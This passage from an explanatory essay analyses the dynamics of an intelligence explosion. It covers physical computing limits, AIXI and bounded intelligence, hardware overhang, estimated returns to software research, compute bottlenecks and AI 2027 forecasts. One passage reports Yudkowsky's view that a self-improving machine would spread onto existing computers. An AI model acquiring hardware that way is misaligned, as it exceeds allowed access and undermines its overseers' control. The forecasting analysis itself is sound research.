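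Lloyd applied the limit to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter, without suggesting that anyone could build it. If all its mass-energy went into computing, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, four times Bremermann's figure. Its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, at more than half a billion degrees. Removing its errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off.

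He also estimated how much computation ordinary matter could perform. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored a bit and took part in 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations per second, or 10²² times NIST's figure for the brain.

Most of this capacity would be useless for making a single mind faster. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross 10 centimeters, and each bit could change more than 300,000 times in that interval, so distant parts of the machine would have to work mostly independently. But even if each of the brain's arithmetic operations took ten thousand of Lloyd's elementary ones, the kilogram could run a trillion minds a million times as fast as ours. Heat and the difficulty of getting data in and out would reduce that number.

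A population could also grow by taking over more matter. Hutter distinguished an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers, from an outward explosion, which turns more and more matter into computers. An inward explosion stops when the matter has become the best computer that physics allows. An outward explosion can spread no faster than light, so the volume it fills can grow at most as the cube of time. After a thousand years of expansion in all directions at nearly the speed of light, doubling the volume would take about 260 more years. Each later doubling would take longer, so neither the exponential growth of an ordinary Moore's law nor the runaway growth in Solomonoff's equations could continue.

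### What a ceiling does to the date

In Yudkowsky's series, which starts from human speed, the first *n* doublings take

4(1 − 2^(−n)) years

A millionfold gain requires 20 doublings, which the researchers complete about two minutes before the fourth anniversary. A ceiling at a million times human speed would keep speed from becoming infinite but hardly change the date. The table shows the effect of several possible ceilings.

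| Highest speed compared with a human | Where the ceiling might come from | When the researchers reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 times | Signals crossing a 300-meter hall | 23 hours before the anniversary |
| 120,000 times | Heat, if fast and reliable erasure costs fifty times Landauer's minimum | 18 minutes before |
| 1 million times | Heat, by Yudkowsky's estimate | 2 minutes before |
| 3 million times | Signals crossing a brain-sized machine | 42 seconds before |

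Whether Yudkowsky or Cannell is right therefore greatly affects how fast machines doing research might eventually think, but it changes when they would reach that speed by only a few minutes.

Progress would probably become harder as the researchers approached the ceiling. A simple way to represent this is to multiply the growth rate in the continuous equation by 1 − *s*/*K*, where *K* is the ceiling:

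ds/dt = (s²/τ)(1 − s/K)

Growth now slows to zero as *s* approaches *K*. With a ceiling of a million, the researchers reach half of it about 18 minutes after the original equation's solution becomes infinite, instead of three minutes before. With a ceiling of a thousand, they reach half of it about five days after.

A low ceiling matters much more than a high one, because the first few doublings take up most of the four years. If speed could double only twice, the researchers would reach the ceiling after three years, at four times their starting speed. A particular technology can stop getting faster long before it reaches physical limits, as the stall in the serial speed of processors since 2004 illustrates.

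The starting speed matters as well. If the first machine researchers already think 750 times as fast as people, only about ten doublings remain before they reach a million times human speed.

Delays and rising difficulty have a much larger effect on the date, because they lengthen the later doublings too. If the first doubling takes two years, and six months of that is factory time that never shrinks, twenty doublings take 13 years. Without that delay, but with each doubling requiring 1.9 times as much research as the one before, twenty doublings take nearly 26 years.

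### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

None of these formulas contains a term for intelligence. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Toby Walsh argued in 2016 that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable, partly because there might be a fundamental physical limit on intelligence. Physics limits how many operations a machine can perform, but the machine's intelligence also depends on which operations it performs, so physics provides no figure for such a limit.

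Any given computer must have some limit on how intelligent its programs can be. Only a finite number of different programs can fit in a fixed amount of memory, so on any scale that gives each program a score, at least one of them scores highest. Nobody knows how to find that program or how far above human ability it would be.

Hutter approached the question through a mathematical definition of intelligence that he had developed with Shane Legg. It treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an environment can be anything from a simple game to a whole simulated world. The score of an agent π is

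Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could produce. *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected performance in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Simple environments therefore get the most weight, as simple patterns do in Solomonoff's theory of prediction. The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1.

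The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the best expected result across all of them. No real computer can run AIXI, because doing so would take unlimited computing power. Real machines could come closer and closer to its score without reaching it.

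Hutter used games to explain how an upper limit on intelligence might rule out an intelligence explosion. If the whole world consisted of tic-tac-toe, a player who never made a mistake would never lose, and no player could be more intelligent. Programs can easily learn to play that well by practicing against themselves. If computers became a billion times as fast, they would only make the same perfect moves sooner.

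Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to examine every possible continuation to the end of the game. There are far too many for any existing computer to examine, so players can keep improving without reaching perfection. Hutter thought the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

Suppose the best chess program scores *I* on a scale where perfect play is 1, and its score rises steadily from 0 to 1 in a year. Nothing explodes. But someone could instead report the score as

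1/(1 − I)

A program that scores 0.9 on the first scale then scores 10 on the second, one that scores 0.99 scores 100, and the reported score goes to infinity at the end of the year. The programs and their games are the same on both scales. Hutter considered the original scale more natural, because a program that scores 1 seems a thousand times as good as one that scores 0.001, not infinitely better. A graph of machine intelligence that rises to infinity may therefore reflect only the choice of scale.

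However, a small difference in score can have large consequences. Hutter gave the example of sports in which a fraction of a second decides who wins. Among machines that all come close to AIXI's score, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survives or gains power. So even though the score is bounded and cannot explode, we can't infer from that bound how much a slightly better machine could affect the world.

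### How far humans are from the limit

Chalmers thought that human thinking is unlikely to be close to the physical limits, and that both speed and intelligence might therefore far exceed human levels even if neither can increase forever. The case for speed is strong because light travels about three million times as fast as a nerve signal and machines can use much more power than a brain, but no such figures support his claim about intelligence.

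Hutter took seriously the possibility that people may already be nearly optimal at reaching their goals, because behavior that once looked irrational has often turned out to be sensible once observers understood what the person was trying to achieve. If so, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than we are, but we could still understand them. Hutter doubted that people are so close to optimal, though he could not rule it out. His reason was that we are more intelligent than dogs, which are more intelligent than worms, and he saw no good reason for the sequence to stop close to us.

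How far people fall short of the best possible performance can depend on the task. An attentive adult can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but the best human chess players turned out to be far below the limit, and programs now beat them easily. Designing intelligent machines seems more like chess, since nobody can list all the possible designs and pick the best. But chess programs have exact rules and can practice as fast as their hardware allows, while researchers often have to discover the rules by experiment.

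Chalmers defined superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Machines can become superintelligent only if the limit on intelligence lies above that point. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, as in his example, a limit at twice human intelligence would stop progress after seven or eight generations, far short of a hundredfold gain. The machines would reach that limit in just under four years if their speed also doubled with each generation, and in about 15 years if it did not. A low limit on intelligence would therefore not prevent a speed explosion, but the resulting machine researchers would think very fast without being much more intelligent than the people who built them.

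## Improving the software while the hardware stays the same

A better algorithm can run on existing chips, so researchers can start using it as soon as they have tested it, without waiting for a new factory. Recent arguments for runaway progress therefore concentrate on software, and the best-known advocate of the hardware loop has abandoned that argument.

### Why Yudkowsky dropped the hardware argument

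Chalmers noted in 2010 that Yudkowsky had marked "Staring into the Singularity" as obsolete. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky explained how his views had changed since he was seventeen, when he was asking what would happen once computers did the research. By 2013 he no longer expected Moore's law to matter much, partly because he thought better algorithms would bring most of the gains. He also thought that a machine that needed computing power would spread onto existing computers rather than wait for a company like Intel to make new ones.

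He treated the choice as one between investments. New chips take years to yield a return, so they earn a low rate of interest compared with a program change that takes effect at once. A machine would turn to chips only after it had run out of quicker options.

The first self-improving machine might already use a large share of the world's computers and still think slowly, so it could not spread much further. Yudkowsky could not rule this out, but he replied that a machine needing so much hardware probably has poor algorithms, so improving them should bring larger gains. Anyone who deliberately built a slow AI on a huge computer, hoping for more time to react, might only be giving it spare hardware to use later. He was uncertain about this, and his reply assumes that somebody can find better algorithms, when a program may waste computing power because nobody knows a better way to do the job.

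Chalmers called software the biggest bottleneck on the path to human-level AI. This is a reason to distrust predicted arrival dates based on hardware trends, but it leaves open whether software or hardware would drive progress afterwards.

### What happens if the software arrives late

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined an argument they found in Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge. According to this argument, computers more powerful than the brain will become cheap within several decades, and somebody will probably write the software within another two decades, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. Critics usually dispute the step from hardware to software.

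Sandberg conceded much of this criticism in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their talk. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and about 20 times as many people worked in computer science, but AI had not improved nearly as much. He suggested that progress might depend on rare insights and on experiments that have to be done in sequence. If so, 10,000 people working for one year would probably not achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

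Like Solomonoff's equations, this argument implies that the longer the software takes, the more abrupt the explosion will be. If the software comes early, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, and they will have to wait for more hardware before they can run many more. If it comes late, computers will have kept improving. After the price of computing has halved five more times, the money that once bought hardware for one machine researcher will buy enough for 32. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". Its owners could use it to run many copies of the AI, faster copies or larger ones. He thought it hard to argue coherently for an explosion that is both late and smooth.

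Today's AI creates an overhang that is missing from this argument, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that the hardware needed to train a leading model could then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words per second. A company that spent everything it had on training the first human-level AI would therefore have enough hardware to run many copies afterwards, even if the software came early.

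The surplus could still be small at first. Eth and Davidson point out that the first machine to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand people. An early explosion could start gently, but only if the first machine researchers need a lot of computing power to run as well as to train.

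### How the software loop works

"Software" here means everything except the hardware: a model's structure, how it learns, its training data, and the programs that let it use tools or work in teams. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or by half about every nine months.

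Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with a simple model. One machine researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers' worth of ideas double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If each doubling takes 50% more papers than the last, the waits are 2, 1.5, 1.125, ... months and add up to eight months. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the waits are 2, 3, 4.5, ... months, and progress slows down.

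The arithmetic is the same as in the hardware loop with an effort ratio of 1.5, except that the unit is months. Every researcher in this model writes one paper a month forever, so the model describes a population explosion. The researchers could instead use each gain to double their own speed. They would finish at least as soon, because papers that have to be written in order would delay them less.

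### One gain, three ways to spend it

If researchers find a way to run a model with half as much computation, they can run twice as many copies, and perhaps make each copy faster. They can also get better answers by running a larger model or spending more computation on each problem. Eth and Davidson give the example of OpenAI, whose step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly made the model faster and cheaper, while the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 made it more capable.

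Improving software on fixed hardware blurs a distinction in the early arguments, where each kind of runaway growth had its own cause. In Solomonoff's argument, cheaper computing led to more researchers. In Yudkowsky's, faster chips led to faster researchers, and in Good's, better designs led to smarter ones. A single software discovery can have any of these effects, depending on how the owner of the computers chooses to use it. That choice still matters if, as Yudkowsky argued in 2013, smarter researchers are worth more than faster ones, and faster researchers are worth more than a larger number of them.

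Some software improvements increase speed more than others. Halving the arithmetic in a model does not halve the time its chips spend exchanging results, so the company may get twice as many copies but only slightly faster ones. But a model that reaches the same conclusion in half as many words finishes in about half the time on the same chips. Yudkowsky similarly wrote that better algorithms could reduce the number of sequential steps in a thought. Software could therefore keep speeding researchers up even after processors stopped getting faster.

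Eth and Davidson put all these gains on one scale by counting any improvement as a doubling if it increases the machines' intellectual output as much as doubling their efficiency would. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating higher quality as equivalent to greater quantity, because this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

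### Estimates of the returns to software research

The software loop runs away if the returns to research, *r*, are greater than 1. Here *r* is the number of times software doubles each time the total research done on it doubles. In the notation used for chips, *r* is λ divided by β, so a runaway again requires λ to be greater than β. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is steady and exponential.

Eth and Davidson used estimates by Epoch AI for several kinds of software. The next table shows what these estimates would imply if the first doubling took a month and *r* stayed constant.

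| Returns, r | Source of the value | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Computer chess | 25 months | Never |
| 1 | Threshold | 10 months | Never |
| 1.2 | Davidson's median estimate | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 1.4 | Image recognition | 4.8 months | 5.6 months |
| 3.5 | Programs that solve logic problems | 2.5 months | 2.6 months |

Even a loop that slows down could bring rapid change at first. With an *r* of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but the first five still happen within ten months and make the software 32 times as good.

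These values are uncertain. Epoch's range for image recognition, 0.8 to 2.4, spans the threshold. The estimate also concerns the cost of training such systems, while the number of researchers in Eth and Davidson's simple model depends on the cost of running a finished system. Cheaper training mainly gives developers a better model for the same money, so this evidence bears more on the researchers' quality than on their number.

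In an online discussion, Davidson gave a median estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. He started at 1.7 and subtracted 0.5 because he expects returns to fall as improvements accumulate. If returns kept falling during an explosion, each doubling would take less time than the last until *r* dropped below 1, and then each would take longer. He also counted gains in AI's efficiency, speed and intelligence separately, and thought that including gains in intelligence made a big difference to whether software improvements alone could cause an explosion.

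Returns in chip research look much better, since a β of about 0.2 means an *r* of about 5. On this evidence, the hardware loop is well above the threshold and the software loop is close to it, though the software loop is much faster.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, compare these loops with another, in which robots build more chip factories.

| Loop | Main delay in each cycle | Chance that it would accelerate on its own | Room for improvement |
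|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | Training a new model, about three months | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Better chips | Putting new technology into factories and making the chips, many months | About 65% | About 6 |
| More chips | Building new factories, years | About 80% | About 5 with energy captured on Earth |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The authors describe all these figures as very rough. They are most confident about the slowest loop because twice as many robots could build twice as many robots. That alone gives steady exponential growth, and any improvement in the robots' design would make it accelerate. An explosion could therefore still happen if the software loop failed, but it would be more gradual, at least at first.

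Their estimate for software assumes that training the first human-level AI would take 10²⁹ operations, compared with roughly 10²⁴ for everything a person learns. Catching up with human learning would account for five of the twelve orders of magnitude of improvement. The other seven are a guess about how much further learning could improve, and nobody has a way to check it. If each thousandfold gain in effective computing continues to produce an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, twelve orders of magnitude would produce four such advances. Most of the possible improvement in software could then go toward making AI more intelligent.

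Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

### Waiting for a model to train

The three months of training resemble the fixed delay in a chip factory. If training always took that long, developers could train at most four generations a year. But better software can shorten it. If training becomes four times as efficient, a company can train a model as good as the last one in about three weeks, or spend the full three months on a much better one. It can also split the gain, for example by doubling the amount of learning and halving the time.

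A company therefore has to give up some quality in each generation to get the next one sooner. It can avoid part of this loss by improving a model it has already trained. Davidson and his co-authors note that developers could implement and test some of these improvements in a day, though they expect the returns to diminish eventually. They think a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days is very unlikely, though earlier writers had discussed one.

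### Whether experiments would run out of computing power

Researchers usually have to test an algorithm to find out whether it works, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments. If the number of machine researchers grew a thousandfold, each would get a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. Researchers who thought a thousand times as fast would have the same problem.

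As with laboratory experiments, extra thought might make up for some of this, and AI researchers can also try ideas on small models first. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked at what AI companies bought as prices changed to estimate how far thought can replace computing. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by shifting strongly towards computing, then computing and researchers' work are probably good substitutes.

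Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a company raises its computing per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing. When σ is above 1, more researchers can make up for scarce computing, and a software explosion requires only that λ exceed β. When σ is below 1, computing eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are. An explosion could then happen only if improvements made later ones so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers would set it off, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

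They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, one per company per year. Their basic calculation gave a σ of 2.58, well above the threshold. They then assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest models. Such experiments have become far more expensive as models have grown. With this assumption, the same data gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that thought cannot replace experiments at all.

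The data cannot show which version is right. The economists' only figure for research computing came from OpenAI, which spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so they warn that its result could be badly wrong.

Software progress could still speed up a lot with a σ below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case that corresponds to a σ of about 0.83, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. At that limit, a year's progress at the old pace would take 12 days. With a σ of 1/2 and equal weight on thought and computing, the same formula gives a limit of only 2 times.

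How far software can improve on the same hardware depends largely on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, though they may learn little from other small experiments. Smarter researchers might find better ways to extrapolate. Researchers who are only faster or more numerous would have more time to look for such methods, but until they found one, they would still have to wait for the same chips to run large experiments.

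### Thirty times as many, thirty times as fast

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, combines number, speed and quality. One of its supporting papers, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), starts with a "superhuman coder", which does programming tasks as well as a company's best programmer and finishes them 30 times as fast. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many of these coders as it has human researchers. The speed requirement is about how long tasks take, so a coder could meet it by needing less thought rather than by thinking 30 times as fast.

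Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that superhuman AI coders would make programming about 100 times as fast but algorithmic progress only five times as fast. People would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. Amdahl's law gives the same fivefold gain if about a fifth of the work cannot speed up.

The next milestone is a machine that matches the best human researcher at every part of AI research, again with 30 times the number and 30 times the speed. The authors expect it to make algorithmic progress 25 times as fast as humans alone would, which is less than the 30 times that the extra speed would give by itself if nothing else limited research. They estimate 250 times for a machine vastly better than any human researcher. The requirements for number and speed stay the same, so they attribute this tenfold gain to quality.

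These factors apply only to algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* attributes about half of recent AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. If algorithms improved ten times as fast and computing power stayed constant, AI as a whole would improve about five times as fast.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. That equals the thinking time of 50 million people, though it doesn't account for the quality of the thinking. Even in this very fast scenario, running the copies to think of ideas would use only 6% of the company's computing power, while experiments to test ideas would use 35%, almost six times as much.

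Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that they relied heavily on intuition, and the project published a revised model at the end of 2025. Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, though the team still saw the scenario's year as one of the most likely.

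### Is the loop already running?

AI systems now do a good deal of AI research. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. But GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced people can solve in hours or days.

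Chan and colleagues consider what would happen after full automation. They cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If returns stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They call the evidence for this limited and the evidence on computing for experiments mixed.

Tadepalli asks whether AI is taking over research quickly enough to produce an explosion, without assuming full automation. The model distinguishes efficiency, the amount of work a given amount of computing can do on tasks that AI already performs, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster but research is still held up by the tasks left to humans, and if only capability improves, the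 same computing power has to cover more tasks.

For efficiency, the baseline growth rate is about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. This gives an *r* of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. Tadepalli measures capability by the length of tasks that AI completes successfully in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and in the model each doubling removes about 60% of the work that only humans can do. Excluding the part due to more computing power, the return on capability is 3.45, well above the threshold.

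When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases, and efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases. Tadepalli compares improvements in efficiency to population growth among machine researchers, so the main doubt is whether their effective number can grow fast enough. But the model also counts better work on tasks AI already does as efficiency, so part of what Good would have called greater intelligence appears as a larger workforce. Because the model also leaves out computing for experiments, even a favorable result does not answer Whitfill and Wu's question.

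Cunningham and colleagues examined whether the loop can already sustain itself. They measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score of general ability, and estimate that progress would keep accelerating without more staff or computing if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity, while 15% would give a fourfold gain. The gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out its reaching 15% soon.

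They also distinguish narrow from broad abilities. AI might become very good at making AI training more efficient without becoming much better at anything else. Chalmers's argument about programming ability allowed for a similar outcome. This narrow self-improvement could give a company vast numbers of very fast AI engineers that are no better than today's models at biology or law.
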